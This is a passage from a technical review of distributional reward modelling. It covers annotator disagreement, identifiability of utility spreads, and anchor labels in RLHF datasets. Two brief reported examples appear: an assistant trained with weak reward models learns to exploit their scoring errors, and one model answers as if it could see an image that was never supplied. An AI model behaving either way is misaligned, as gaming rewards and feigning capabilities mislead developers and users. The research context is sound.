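Length was the most common cause of spread in both datasets. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. A reward model's input includes the length of each reply but not how much the reader wanted to read. In another example, a prompt told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One reply described the server's virtues and another displayed a command prompt, and the missing variable was what the user meant. When replies contain errors, annotators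 may agree that mistakes are bad but differ over whether they noticed one or how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts play a part in more than 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. This supports the premise of DPL, though the researchers relied on their own reading of the texts and did not ask the annotators to explain their choices.

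### Confident scores on divided pairs

The same paper tested whether the scores of ordinary reward models reflect these splits. It trained one model by regression to predict each reply's aggregated HelpSteer2 score. On pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the model's scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was still 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences in both directions, compared with 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. An assistant trained on such scores would get nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer everybody prefers.

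Language models used as judges behaved the same way. With the judging prompt from Chatbot Arena's Arena-Hard benchmark, the judge picked a winner in 73% of MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on one and in 76% of pairs where they were sharply divided. It picked one in only 43% of the pairs that annotators considered ties, so its verdicts helped identify replies of equal quality but not replies that divided annotators.

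### Ties, strength and correlation

Zhang and colleagues then built a mean-and-variance model of their own. It brings back the correlation $\rho$ from Thurstone's full equation, which lowers the variance of the difference between the two draws by $2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$. For each training pair, they set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called it a tie, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ between 0 and 1. They reasoned that people who find two replies similar will give them similar utilities. After training, they used only the means and variances.

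The model also predicts how strong a preference is. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Since either option can be preferred, there are five possible labels. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities of these labels and the shares of annotators who chose them.

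These extra labels give direct information about the spread. Suppose two replies have equal means and uncorrelated draws. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will significantly prefer either reply. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 19% will call a tie and 24% will significantly prefer each reply. Under the original DPL loss, the predicted vote would be 50–50 in both cases, so only comparisons with other replies could distinguish them.

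The correlation affects the same pair differently, by reducing the spread of the difference between their utilities. If half the annotators call a tie and $\eta$ is 1, then $\rho$ is 0.5. With standard deviations of 1.5, the standard deviation of the difference then falls from 2.12 to 1.50. Two long-winded replies can therefore both keep wide distributions even though most people have little preference between them.

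For HelpSteer2, which has scores for individual replies, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict what share of annotators will give a reply each score from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive a reply is by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. This product is highest, at 0.25, when half the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5, and it is zero if everyone gives a 3. Unlike DPL, the classifier needs absolute scores.

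### How well the models spot divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is the share of individual judgements that match the model's ranking of the two replies. A pair counted as divisive if some annotators significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair, so guessing scores 0.5. For single-score models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as the sign of a divisive pair. For mean-and-variance models, they weighed the gap between the means against the sum of the standard deviations.

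| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BTL, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| BTL, every annotator's label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression on every score | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean-and-variance, original DPL loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
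| Score classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models also did worse than guessing on MultiPref (0.494 for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.400 for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model). This is probably because single-score models give their smallest score gaps to pairs that annotators consider equally good, so a small gap indicates a tie more often than a disagreement. Training on every annotator's label didn't help, because a single score can't distinguish the two.

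The models that output a distribution all score above 0.5, which is the most direct evidence so far that a learned spread reflects real disagreement among people. However, the signal is weak. A developer who used it to choose pairs for manual review would find roughly twice as many divisive pairs as by choosing at random, but most of the chosen pairs would be false alarms. In the tenth of MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues' model rated most divisive, about 20% would really be divisive, compared with 11% of pairs picked at random. For the classifier on HelpSteer2, the figures are about 30% and 15%. These estimates assume that the scores for divisive and non-divisive pairs follow normal curves of equal width.

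*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a similar limit in models trained on graded ratings. The models' predicted variance rose with the variance of human ratings, but the predictions clustered in the middle of the range. They rarely reached zero, even for the items with the least disagreement, and did not separate moderate from high disagreement well. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often ranked items by disagreement better than models that predicted the variance directly. On this evidence, a developer can use the spread to decide which items to read first, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much people disagree.

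### What produced the improvement

On MultiPref, the model with correlation and extra labels improved on the original DPL loss by 13 percentage points in accuracy and from 0.549 to 0.615 in AUROC. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the correlation, which relaxes DPL's least realistic assumption, that draws are independent. Zhang and colleagues changed several things at once and did not test them separately. Their model also used ties, which the original loss ignores, and distinguished slight from significant preferences. For stability, they added 0.05 to each predicted label probability before rescaling, which limits the penalty for an unexpected label. The correlation may even have been switched off, because they tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for $\eta$, where 0 means no correlation, and did not report which one they kept.

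The baseline's accuracy is also suspiciously low. It reached 53.3%, barely better than a coin toss, while a BTL model trained on the same individual labels reached 64.8%. The loss itself evidently doesn't ruin accuracy, since the mean-and-variance model matched its single-score counterpart in the 2023 experiments. But the two groups used different language models, and Zhang and colleagues trained with larger batches and a learning rate nearly 17 times higher, and replaced the normal curve's $\Phi$ with the logistic function. Any of these differences might have made training harder. A model that hasn't learned which replies people prefer is a poor test of whether its spreads are informative, so the AUROC of 0.549 may understate what DPL can do.

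On HelpSteer2, the changes also raised accuracy by 11 points but AUROC by less than 0.01. The AUROC gain on MultiPref is larger but uncertain, because only about 55 of the 500 test pairs are divisive, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.04 for each AUROC. The changes clearly improved the means, but it is harder to tell whether they made the spreads more informative. The best detector of divisive pairs on HelpSteer2 was the classifier, which learned from the scores given to individual replies.

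### From a wide spread to its cause

Even a perfect detector of divided votes could not identify the cause of the division. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split 50–50 on the same pair. In the first, every annotator is undecided and chooses at random. In the second, half the annotators firmly prefer one reply and half the other, and all would choose the same way again. In the third, nobody has a preference, but everyone has to choose. They prove that no test based only on anonymous forced choices can reliably tell such populations apart, even with unlimited votes. A developer would want to average out the disagreement in the first population, serve the two groups in the second differently, and improve the form used for the third.

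All three seem to occur in practice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One participant in PRISM saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a plain hello three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, when one annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

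Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of them and had made one up on the spot in 14. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, these counts don't show how common these problems are.

Such instability does not always cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks also miss an important case, in which annotators faithfully apply different readings of the same word. For example,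 one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In DPL's terms, the missing variable is how each annotator interpreted the question.

Forced choices between acceptable replies are common too. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Malaysian study, let 20 participants accept or reject each of three replies separately. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three people who judged them. For instance, the year of the country's independence can be 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for the federation that became Malaysia. The 79% is less striking than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of all replies, and scattering that many acceptances at random would produce about 80%. But people did often accept several replies, and if they have to choose between two such replies, the dataset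 will record disagreement where nobody objects to either.

Researchers can also attribute disagreement in the same votes to unreliable annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for every annotator in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where Zhang and colleagues found mostly differences of taste. The average score was 0.65 in MultiPref and 0.62 in HelpSteer2, and MultiPref had a tail of annotators below 0.4. The method gives less weight to annotators with low scores. If the score depends on agreement with other people, someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones will look unreliable, and the weighting will suppress the preference that DPL is meant to expose.

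Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses that DPL gives a wide spread. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to real users' requests. They ran their classifier on replies from five leading models, averaged the divisiveness scores for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred the complying reply in all 21. A model asked the user to clarify in six cases and lost five of them. Zhang and colleagues propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks, because they penalise models for following a reasonable policy.

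One of the three most divisive prompts linked to an image of an integral and asked the model to evaluate it by three methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and began to calculate. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and asked for the formula. The judge gave Claude 8 points and GPT-4 Turbo 3. The classifier gave a high score both to this prompt and to a request for a violent story that one model wrote and another declined. The researchers had to read the replies to learn that the first case was about honesty over a missing picture and the second was about taste and safety.

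## Why comparisons alone do not fix the spread

A developer who reads the responses with the widest spreads relies on DPL to rank those spreads correctly. A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much, so the width of each distribution depends partly on DPL's assumptions. DPL models each response's utility as a normal distribution or a distribution over an evenly spaced grid, and it draws the utilities of the two responses independently. Other assumptions can fit the same comparisons equally well and give different spreads.

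### Two worlds with the same votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses by expected utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two responses and a fair coin as the hidden context. Response $a$ is always worth 0, and response $b$ has different utilities in two possible worlds:

| Utility of $b$ | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
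|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First world | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second world | 1 | −3 | −1 |

People choose $b$ on heads and $a$ on tails, so the votes split 50–50 in both worlds. A method that turns the same data into the same scores must therefore rank the two responses the same way in both. If it ranks $a$ higher, it is wrong in the first world; if it ranks $b$ higher, it is wrong in the second; and a tie is wrong in both. The theorem applies to DPL's means as well as to a single-score model's scores, because DPL learns from the same comparisons.

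The standard deviation of $b$ is 2 in both worlds, so this example concerns only the mean. But the spread can also change without affecting the votes. If $b$ were worth 1 to half the students and −1 to the other half, its standard deviation would be 1. If it were worth 100 and −100 instead, its standard deviation would be 100, and the votes would still split evenly. Adding more responses doesn't help, because a student whose utilities were all multiplied by ten would still make the same choice from every pair. Even a complete ranking from every student would not determine the sizes of the utilities.

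Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Comparisons identify the vote shares and anything computed from them, such as Borda counts. Identifying a mean or a spread requires further assumptions.

### Shift and scale

Normal curves settle some of this. In the mean-and-variance model, multiply every mean and standard deviation by a positive number $c$, then add a constant $k$ to every mean. The predicted vote becomes

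$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(c\mu_a + k) - (c\mu_b + k)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_a^2 + c^2\sigma_b^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

which is the original prediction. Fang and colleagues point out that a BTL model has only the first freedom, to add a constant, because the size of its noise is fixed. A standard deviation of 2 from a DPL model therefore has no meaning by itself. Another run could double every mean and every standard deviation and fit the votes exactly as well.

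The explained variance is safe from both changes. The constant $k$ doesn't affect a variance, and the factor $c$ cancels:

$$r^2 = \frac{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}.$$

The ratio of two spreads also stays the same, so the model can still rank responses by how divisive they are.

This protection requires one shift and one scale for the whole dataset. In the 2023 theory, pairs are drawn at random from all responses, but in HH-RLHF people compared only replies to the same conversation, so no one compared a reply about tax forms with a reply about pasta. Each prompt's utilities can therefore be shifted and scaled separately without changing the predicted votes, but this can change $r^2$. If two prompts each have two replies with mean utilities of 0 and 1, and every standard deviation is 1, the explained variance $r^2$ is 0.20. Adding 10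 to both means for the second prompt raises $r^2$ to 0.96 without changing the prediction for any pair that people could have compared.

A real reward model scores all prompts with the same weights, which limits how freely it can shift the scores for one prompt relative to those for another. The relative levels of different prompts then depend on the network, and only indirectly on the votes. The $r^2$ values for HH-RLHF depend partly on how the network sets these levels, which is another reason to compare those values only with one another.

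Fang and colleagues also found that the means and spreads of a mean-and-variance model trained on HelpSteer2 were strongly correlated, which they attribute to the lack of identification. A single shift and scale for all prompts cannot cause this, because neither changes a correlation coefficient. Separate scales for separate prompts could, since a larger scale increases a prompt's means and spreads together. The correlation could also be real, if annotators disagree more about some levels of quality than others. Whatever the cause, a spread that closely follows the mean adds little to an ordinary score.

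### Equal means and too few rivals

When two responses have equal means, the model predicts that each will get 50% of the votes whatever their spreads, because $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. If all responses had the same mean, even unlimited comparisons would contain no information about spread. A developer with a capable assistant is most likely to collect uniformly good replies, which come close to this case.

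Unequal means are not enough either if there are few responses. These two sets of normal distributions make identical predictions for three responses:

| Response | Mean, first version | Standard deviation | Mean, second version | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.34 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| Highest | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |

In both versions, the middle response beats the lowest 76% of the time, the highest beats the middle 76% of the time, and the highest beats the lowest 92% of the time. People vary equally about all three responses in the first version, but in the second they vary three times as much about the lowest as about the highest. Rescaling cannot turn one set of standard deviations into the other. Thurstone calculated that, with independent draws, adding a fourth response gives as many equations as unknowns.

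### Respacing the grid

The categorical model has more freedom, which also makes it more ambiguous. Its loss uses the grid values only to decide which of two draws is higher, and the entropy bonus uses only the probabilities. A developer can therefore change the grid values without changing the training objective or any prediction, as long as the values stay in the same order.

Suppose that one reply has half its probability on each of the two lowest values of a four-value grid, and another reply has half on each of the two highest. Three grids give:

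| Grid values | Standard deviation, lower reply | Standard deviation, higher reply | $r^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0, 0.05, 0.95, 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.997 |

The two replies are equally divisive on the even grid, but on the second grid the lower reply has eight times the spread of the higher one. The 2023 model's even spacing is a convention, so its $r^2$ values depend partly on that convention. Using the same grid for two datasets makes a comparison fairer, but a different spacing could still change which has the lower $r^2$ if one dataset's disagreements lie low on the grid and the other's lie high.

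Respacing can also reverse the order of two means. It cannot reverse the order of two lower quantiles (the values below which a small stated fraction of each distribution lies), because a quantile of a categorical distribution is itself a grid value and keeps its place in the order. The effects of the different changes are:

| Quantity | One shift and scale for all | Separate shift and scale per prompt | Respaced grid |
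|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted vote between replies to one prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Size of a spread | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Which reply has the wider spread | Unchanged | Unchanged within a prompt | Can change |
| Which reply has the higher mean | Unchanged | Unchanged within a prompt | Can change |
| Which reply has the higher lower quantile | Unchanged | Unchanged within a prompt | Unchanged |
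| Explained variance | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |

The last column also applies to the mean-and-variance model. Stretching a normal curve unevenly produces a curve that is no longer normal, but the scale is set only by the assumption of normality. Take two replies with means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. If a person's true utility is the exponential of the model's number, every choice stays the same, but the standard deviations become 0.60 and 4.5. The votes provide no evidence about which scale is right, so a developer who says that people disagree equally about these two replies is assuming that the normal scale is the right one.

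### One person, two draws

DPL draws the utilities of the two responses separately, although one person, in one context, judges both. The simplest case where this matters is a context that raises or lowers every utility equally. Suppose three replies are worth 1, 2 and 3 on average, and half the annotators are cheerful, which adds 10 to every utility, while the other half are gloomy, which subtracts 10. The true standard deviation of every reply's utility is 10, and the true $r^2$ is below 0.01. But everyone ranks the replies in the same order, so the votes are unanimous, and DPL fits them best with spreads close to zero and an $r^2$ close to 1. A developer looking for disagreement would correctly conclude from this fit that there is none, but the fit is wrong about how $u(a,z)$ varies with $z$, which is what DPL is officially meant to estimate.

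In the 2023 simulation, the true distributions are not the best fit. A shared coin flip makes every response worth either double its number or nothing. Between responses numbered 0.85 and 0.95, the 0.95 response wins 75% of the time, but drawing independently from the true distributions gives it only a 62.5% chance. That prediction has an average loss of 0.598, compared with a best possible loss of 0.562.

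A false set of distributions fits the votes better. It keeps the high values but replaces the zeros with numbers slightly below zero, a little higher for 0.95 than for 0.85. Then 0.95 also wins when both draws are low, and the predicted rate rises to exactly 75%. If the replacements follow the order of the responses throughout the affected range, these distributions reproduce every vote share in the simulation. Maximum likelihood would therefore select them over the true distributions. The error is harmless here because the added differences can be tiny and barely change the spreads, but nothing guarantees that it will stay small in other data.

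### Which reply carries the variation

The Pell Grant example shows a more awkward problem: comparisons alone don't determine which replies people disagree about. In the original account, the grant reply is worth 10 to low-income students and −1 to the rest, and the value of every other reply doesn't depend on income. Now suppose that the grant reply is worth 0 to everybody, while every other reply is worth 10 less to low-income students and 1 more to the rest. Each student's utility differences and choices are the same as before, but the students now disagree about every reply except the grant reply.

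DPL favours the first account because it draws each reply's utility separately. Students agree when they compare two replies that don't mention the grant, so wide independent distributions for those replies would wrongly predict disagreement. A wide distribution for the grant reply alone fits better. That conclusion is plausible here, but the same reasoning can go wrong. Suppose that half the annotators hate long replies, nobody minds short ones, and nearly all the replies in a dataset are long. The annotators mostly agree when they compare two long replies and disagree when they compare a long reply with a short one. DPL would then tend to give the wide distributions to the few short replies, even though the annotators' feelings differ about the long ones.

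Psychometricians worked out the general form of this ambiguity two decades before DPL. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, already described it as well known that Thurstone's Cases III and V are not the only way to represent paired comparisons. Tsai, in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*, later gave a rule for generating the alternatives. Let $\sigma_{ik}$ be the covariance between the utilities of items $i$ and $k$. Choose any positive $c$ and one number $d_i$ for each item, and set

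$$\sigma_i^2 \to c\,\sigma_i^2 + 2d_i, \qquad \sigma_{ik} \to c\,\sigma_{ik} + d_i + d_k.$$

The variance of the difference between two utilities is $\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 2\sigma_{ik}$. The added terms contribute $2d_i + 2d_k - 2(d_i + d_k) = 0$, so this variance is simply multiplied by $c$. If the means are multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$, every prediction stays the same. The only restriction is that the new variances and covariances form a valid covariance matrix.

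In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt applied the rule to 57 Spanish psychology students' rankings of academic, clinical, educational and industrial careers. A model with independent utilities, all with a variance of 1, fitted the rankings adequately. So did a model with correlated utilities and variances of 1.6, 3, 1.6 and 3.2, because the rule makes the two equivalent. The students vary equally about all four careers in the first model, but in the second the variance for industrial psychology is twice that for academic psychology. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt conclude that researchers can interpret the estimates only relative to one another, and that a good fit for an independent model doesn't show that the utilities are independent.

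*Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) sets every variance to 1 to make the correlated model easier to interpret, and shows that a solution of this form exists whatever the true covariances are. So if a model allows correlations, comparisons alone can never establish that two responses have different spreads, because equal spreads with suitable correlations can always explain the same votes. When DPL finds that one response has a wider distribution than another, that finding depends on its assumption that utilities are uncorrelated.

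These psychometric results assume that every respondent judges every pair, which favors DPL because the data then show how one person's choices go together. If most reward-model annotators see a given prompt only once, and the dataset pools their votes anonymously, only the vote shares remain. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that vote shares are not enough to recover correlated normal utilities. For any three or more responses, infinitely many other combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise vote shares, even after one fixes the shift and the scale and removes variation common to all responses. The reason is easiest to see when no vote is exactly even. If the means change slightly, the standard deviation of each pair's utility difference can change in proportion to the difference in means, which keeps that pair's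 vote share the same. This requires adjusting each pair separately, which a model with independent utilities cannot do.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also showed what happens to a model that tries to learn correlations from pairs anyway. On simulated data it found correlations where there were none, and its answers could depend on where training started. In one test with equal means, it had to predict a person's choice between two items from the same person's ranking of four others. Its median accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, while a model trained on people's favourite of three items reached 79%. On films with at least 150,000 Netflix ratings, the pairwise model was right 56% of the time, compared with 61% for a simpler model without correlations. Adding correlations to DPL without adding other data could therefore make it worse. (The variant by Zhang and colleagues gets its correlation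 from annotators' ties.)

Assuming independence avoids this problem, but real preferences can violate it. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt asked 294 Spanish undergraduates to choose one car from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven small cars. A model with independent utilities and unequal variances failed the test of fit, while one with correlated utilities passed comfortably. The students' tastes for the Citroën AX and the Peugeot 106 were more closely linked than their tastes for the Citroën and the Volkswagen Polo. Replies from language models probably share at least as many features as small cars do, including length, tone and willingness to answer.

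### When the relative spread is still meaningful

A defender of DPL can reply that nobody needs the spread in absolute units. To decide what to read first, a developer needs only to know which replies are more divisive than others. This reply is correct under a weaker assumption than full independence. Suppose that

$$u(a,z) = \mu_a + w(z) + e_a(z),$$

where $w$ is a shift common to all replies, such as a cheerful mood, and the $e_a$ are independent normal variables with a separate variance $\tau_a^2$ for each reply. The common shift cancels in every comparison, and the difference between $a$ and $b$ has variance $\tau_a^2 + \tau_b^2$. DPL's likelihood then has the right form, with $\tau_a$ in place of the total standard deviation. If the shift is also independent of the other terms, the true variance of every reply is $\tau_a^2$ plus the same constant, so ranking replies by $\tau_a$ gives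 the same order as ranking them by their true spreads. The learned $r^2$ will be too high, because it leaves out the common shift.

The data must also contain enough rivals of different quality to estimate $\tau_a$. Comparisons within one prompt only support a ranking within that prompt, so to rank spreads across prompts, a developer has to assume that the network applies one scale to all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues left open when DPL recovers the true distributions, and these conditions are at best a partial answer for the normal case.

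The independence of the $e_a$ is the hardest condition to defend. A taste for short replies affects all long replies, and a low family income affects every reply about money. In HH-RLHF, the mixed objectives push some pairs in opposite directions. An answer to a hostile request may be worth 1 and a refusal −1 under the helpfulness standard, with the values reversed under the harmlessness standard. The difference between the two utilities then has a variance of 4, whereas independent draws would give 2. For this pair, DPL would have to exaggerate the spreads relative to the gap between the means, or shrink the gap.

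How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the spread. Someone who reads both replies in a pair will see the disagreement no matter which reply DPL gave the wide distribution. An automatic penalty for wide distributions is riskier, because in the example with few short replies it would lower the scores of the replies that nobody objected to. To find out which reply people disagree about, a developer needs information about individual replies, such as whether each is good enough on its own.

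## Extra labels that make the spread measurable

A developer who wants to know which of two replies people disagree about can ask about each reply separately. Fang and colleagues do this with anchor labels. Each reply gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality, such as "acceptable", and one for whether it meets a higher standard, such as "good".

### Two thresholds for two unknowns

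Let $q_1$ be the share of people for whom a reply's utility reaches the low threshold $t_1$, and $q_2$ the share for whom it reaches the high threshold $t_2$. If the utility is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t_k}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k) = \frac{\mu - t_k}{\sigma} \quad (k = 1, 2).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $\mu$, and what remains gives the spread and then the mean:

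$$\sigma = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply passes the low one for 84% of people and the high one for 50%. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the reply passed the low threshold for only 69% of people, $z_1$ would be about 0.5, and the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

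The formula involves only one reply, so it needs no assumption about how a person's utilities for different replies are related, and it works even if all the replies are equally good. The thresholds also set the same zero point and unit for every prompt. However, the formula assumes that everyone places "acceptable" and "good" at the same utilities. If they don't, a strict grader and a lenient one who like a reply equally will appear to disagree about it.

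The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that utilities follow a normal curve. The Pell Grant reply is worth 10 to a fifth of the students and −1 to the rest, so the true standard deviation is 4.4. With thresholds at 0 and 1, the reply passes both for the same 20% of students, so $z_1$ equals $z_2$ and the estimated spread is infinite. With thresholds at −2 and 0, the reply passes the lower one for every student, so $z_1$ is infinite and the estimated spread is zero. More thresholds would trace out the real distribution, but annotators would have to answer more questions about every reply.

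In practice, the network pools similar replies, as it does with comparisons, so nobody needs to collect pass rates for each one. The two labels put a reply into one of three classes (below both thresholds, between them, or above both), with probabilities $1-q_1$, $q_1-q_2$ and $q_2$. Fang and colleagues add 0.1 times the negative log-probability of the observed class to the usual comparison loss. They prove that, with this added term, the error in the estimated means and spreads shrinks at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets, so more comparisons cannot make up for having too few anchors.

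In the simulation, the anchor labels came from the same normal distributions as the votes. The anchored model recovered the means and the spreads, and it outperformed the plain mean-and-variance model even when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

### Anchors from other models

Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI. They produced one version with a Skywork reward model and two more with the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness and safety. A weighted sum turned the six ratings into one score. The researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in the training data.

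They trained on comparisons from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM (in which ten reward models take the place of human voters). There were three baselines: a BTL model trained on vote shares, a BTL model trained on majority labels, and a mean-and-variance model without anchors. These are some of the accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent, for Llama 3 models of different sizes:

| Training data and model size | BTL, vote shares | BTL, majority | Mean-and-variance | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
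|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

Without anchors, the mean-and-variance model is usually within about 1.5 points of the BTL model trained on vote shares, so unequal spreads alone evidently do little for accuracy. Anchors add 5 to 9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref and almost nothing in the last two rows. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, PPE-P. Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer3, the best anchored model scored 63.0 on PPE-P, compared with 60.9 for BTL. When the training data was MultiPref, BTL scored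 higher, with 59.3 against 58.2 for the model with DeepSeek-Flash anchors.

The anchored models may have done better simply because they learned from a better model. The Skywork anchor source alone scores 93.1 on RewardBench, far above any model in the table. The comparison lacks a useful control, a BTL model trained with the same quality labels. But learning from a better model can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Flash scores 81.7 and three of the models in the table that were anchored to it scored higher.

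A more serious problem for DPL is that the closed form needs the share of *people* for whom a reply is good enough, but these anchors come from a reward model. The reward model gives a reply the same score every time, so a reply that half the annotators love and half detest still lands in one class. The anchored model can therefore learn about disagreement only from the comparisons, and Fang and colleagues discarded every pair whose votes split exactly in half. The anchors did weaken the correlation between means and spreads, which is a good sign. But the tests on real data measured only accuracy and calibration, so they don't show whether a wide spread marks a reply that people disagree about. To find out, a developer would have to ask the annotators who disagreed the two questions.

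Anchors also helped when the scores were used to train an assistant. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimization, using reward models fitted to MultiPref, and judged its replies to 500 held-out prompts with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. Quality stayed high throughout with anchored reward models. It soon fell with the plain mean-and-variance model and with BTL on majority labels, as the assistant learned to exploit errors in the scores. Those two models had done about as well as the BTL model trained on vote shares when used only to pick the best of up to 64 replies. Because UltraRM-13b gives each reply a single score, the runs provide some evidence about resistance to exploitation but very little about how well the assistant served people with different tastes.

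### Asking the same person twice

Another difficulty is that real people don't always give the same answer. Saravanan and colleagues work out which extra labels distinguish their three populations that could each produce a 50–50 vote: people who are undecided, people split into two firm camps, and people who have no preference but must choose.

Count a vote for $a$ as +1 and a vote for $b$ as −1. If one annotator answered the same question many times, the votes would average some number $m$ between −1 and +1. The variance of $m$ across annotators is the persistent part of the disagreement. Two different people disagree with probability $\tfrac12(1 - \mathbb{E}[m]^2)$, and one person asked twice gives different answers with probability $\tfrac12(1 - \mathbb{E}[m^2])$. The gap is therefore

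$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[m^2] - \mathbb{E}[m]^2\big) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

Suppose half the annotators choose $a$ nine times in ten and the other half choose it one time in ten. The vote splits evenly, so two different people disagree 50% of the time. One person asked twice gives two different answers with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%. The gap is 32 percentage points, and the persistent disagreement is 0.64 out of a possible 1.

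Repeats can't separate an undecided annotator from one who thinks the replies are equally good, because both answer at random. An option to abstain or call a tie does that:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | Would abstain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undecided, chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference, has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

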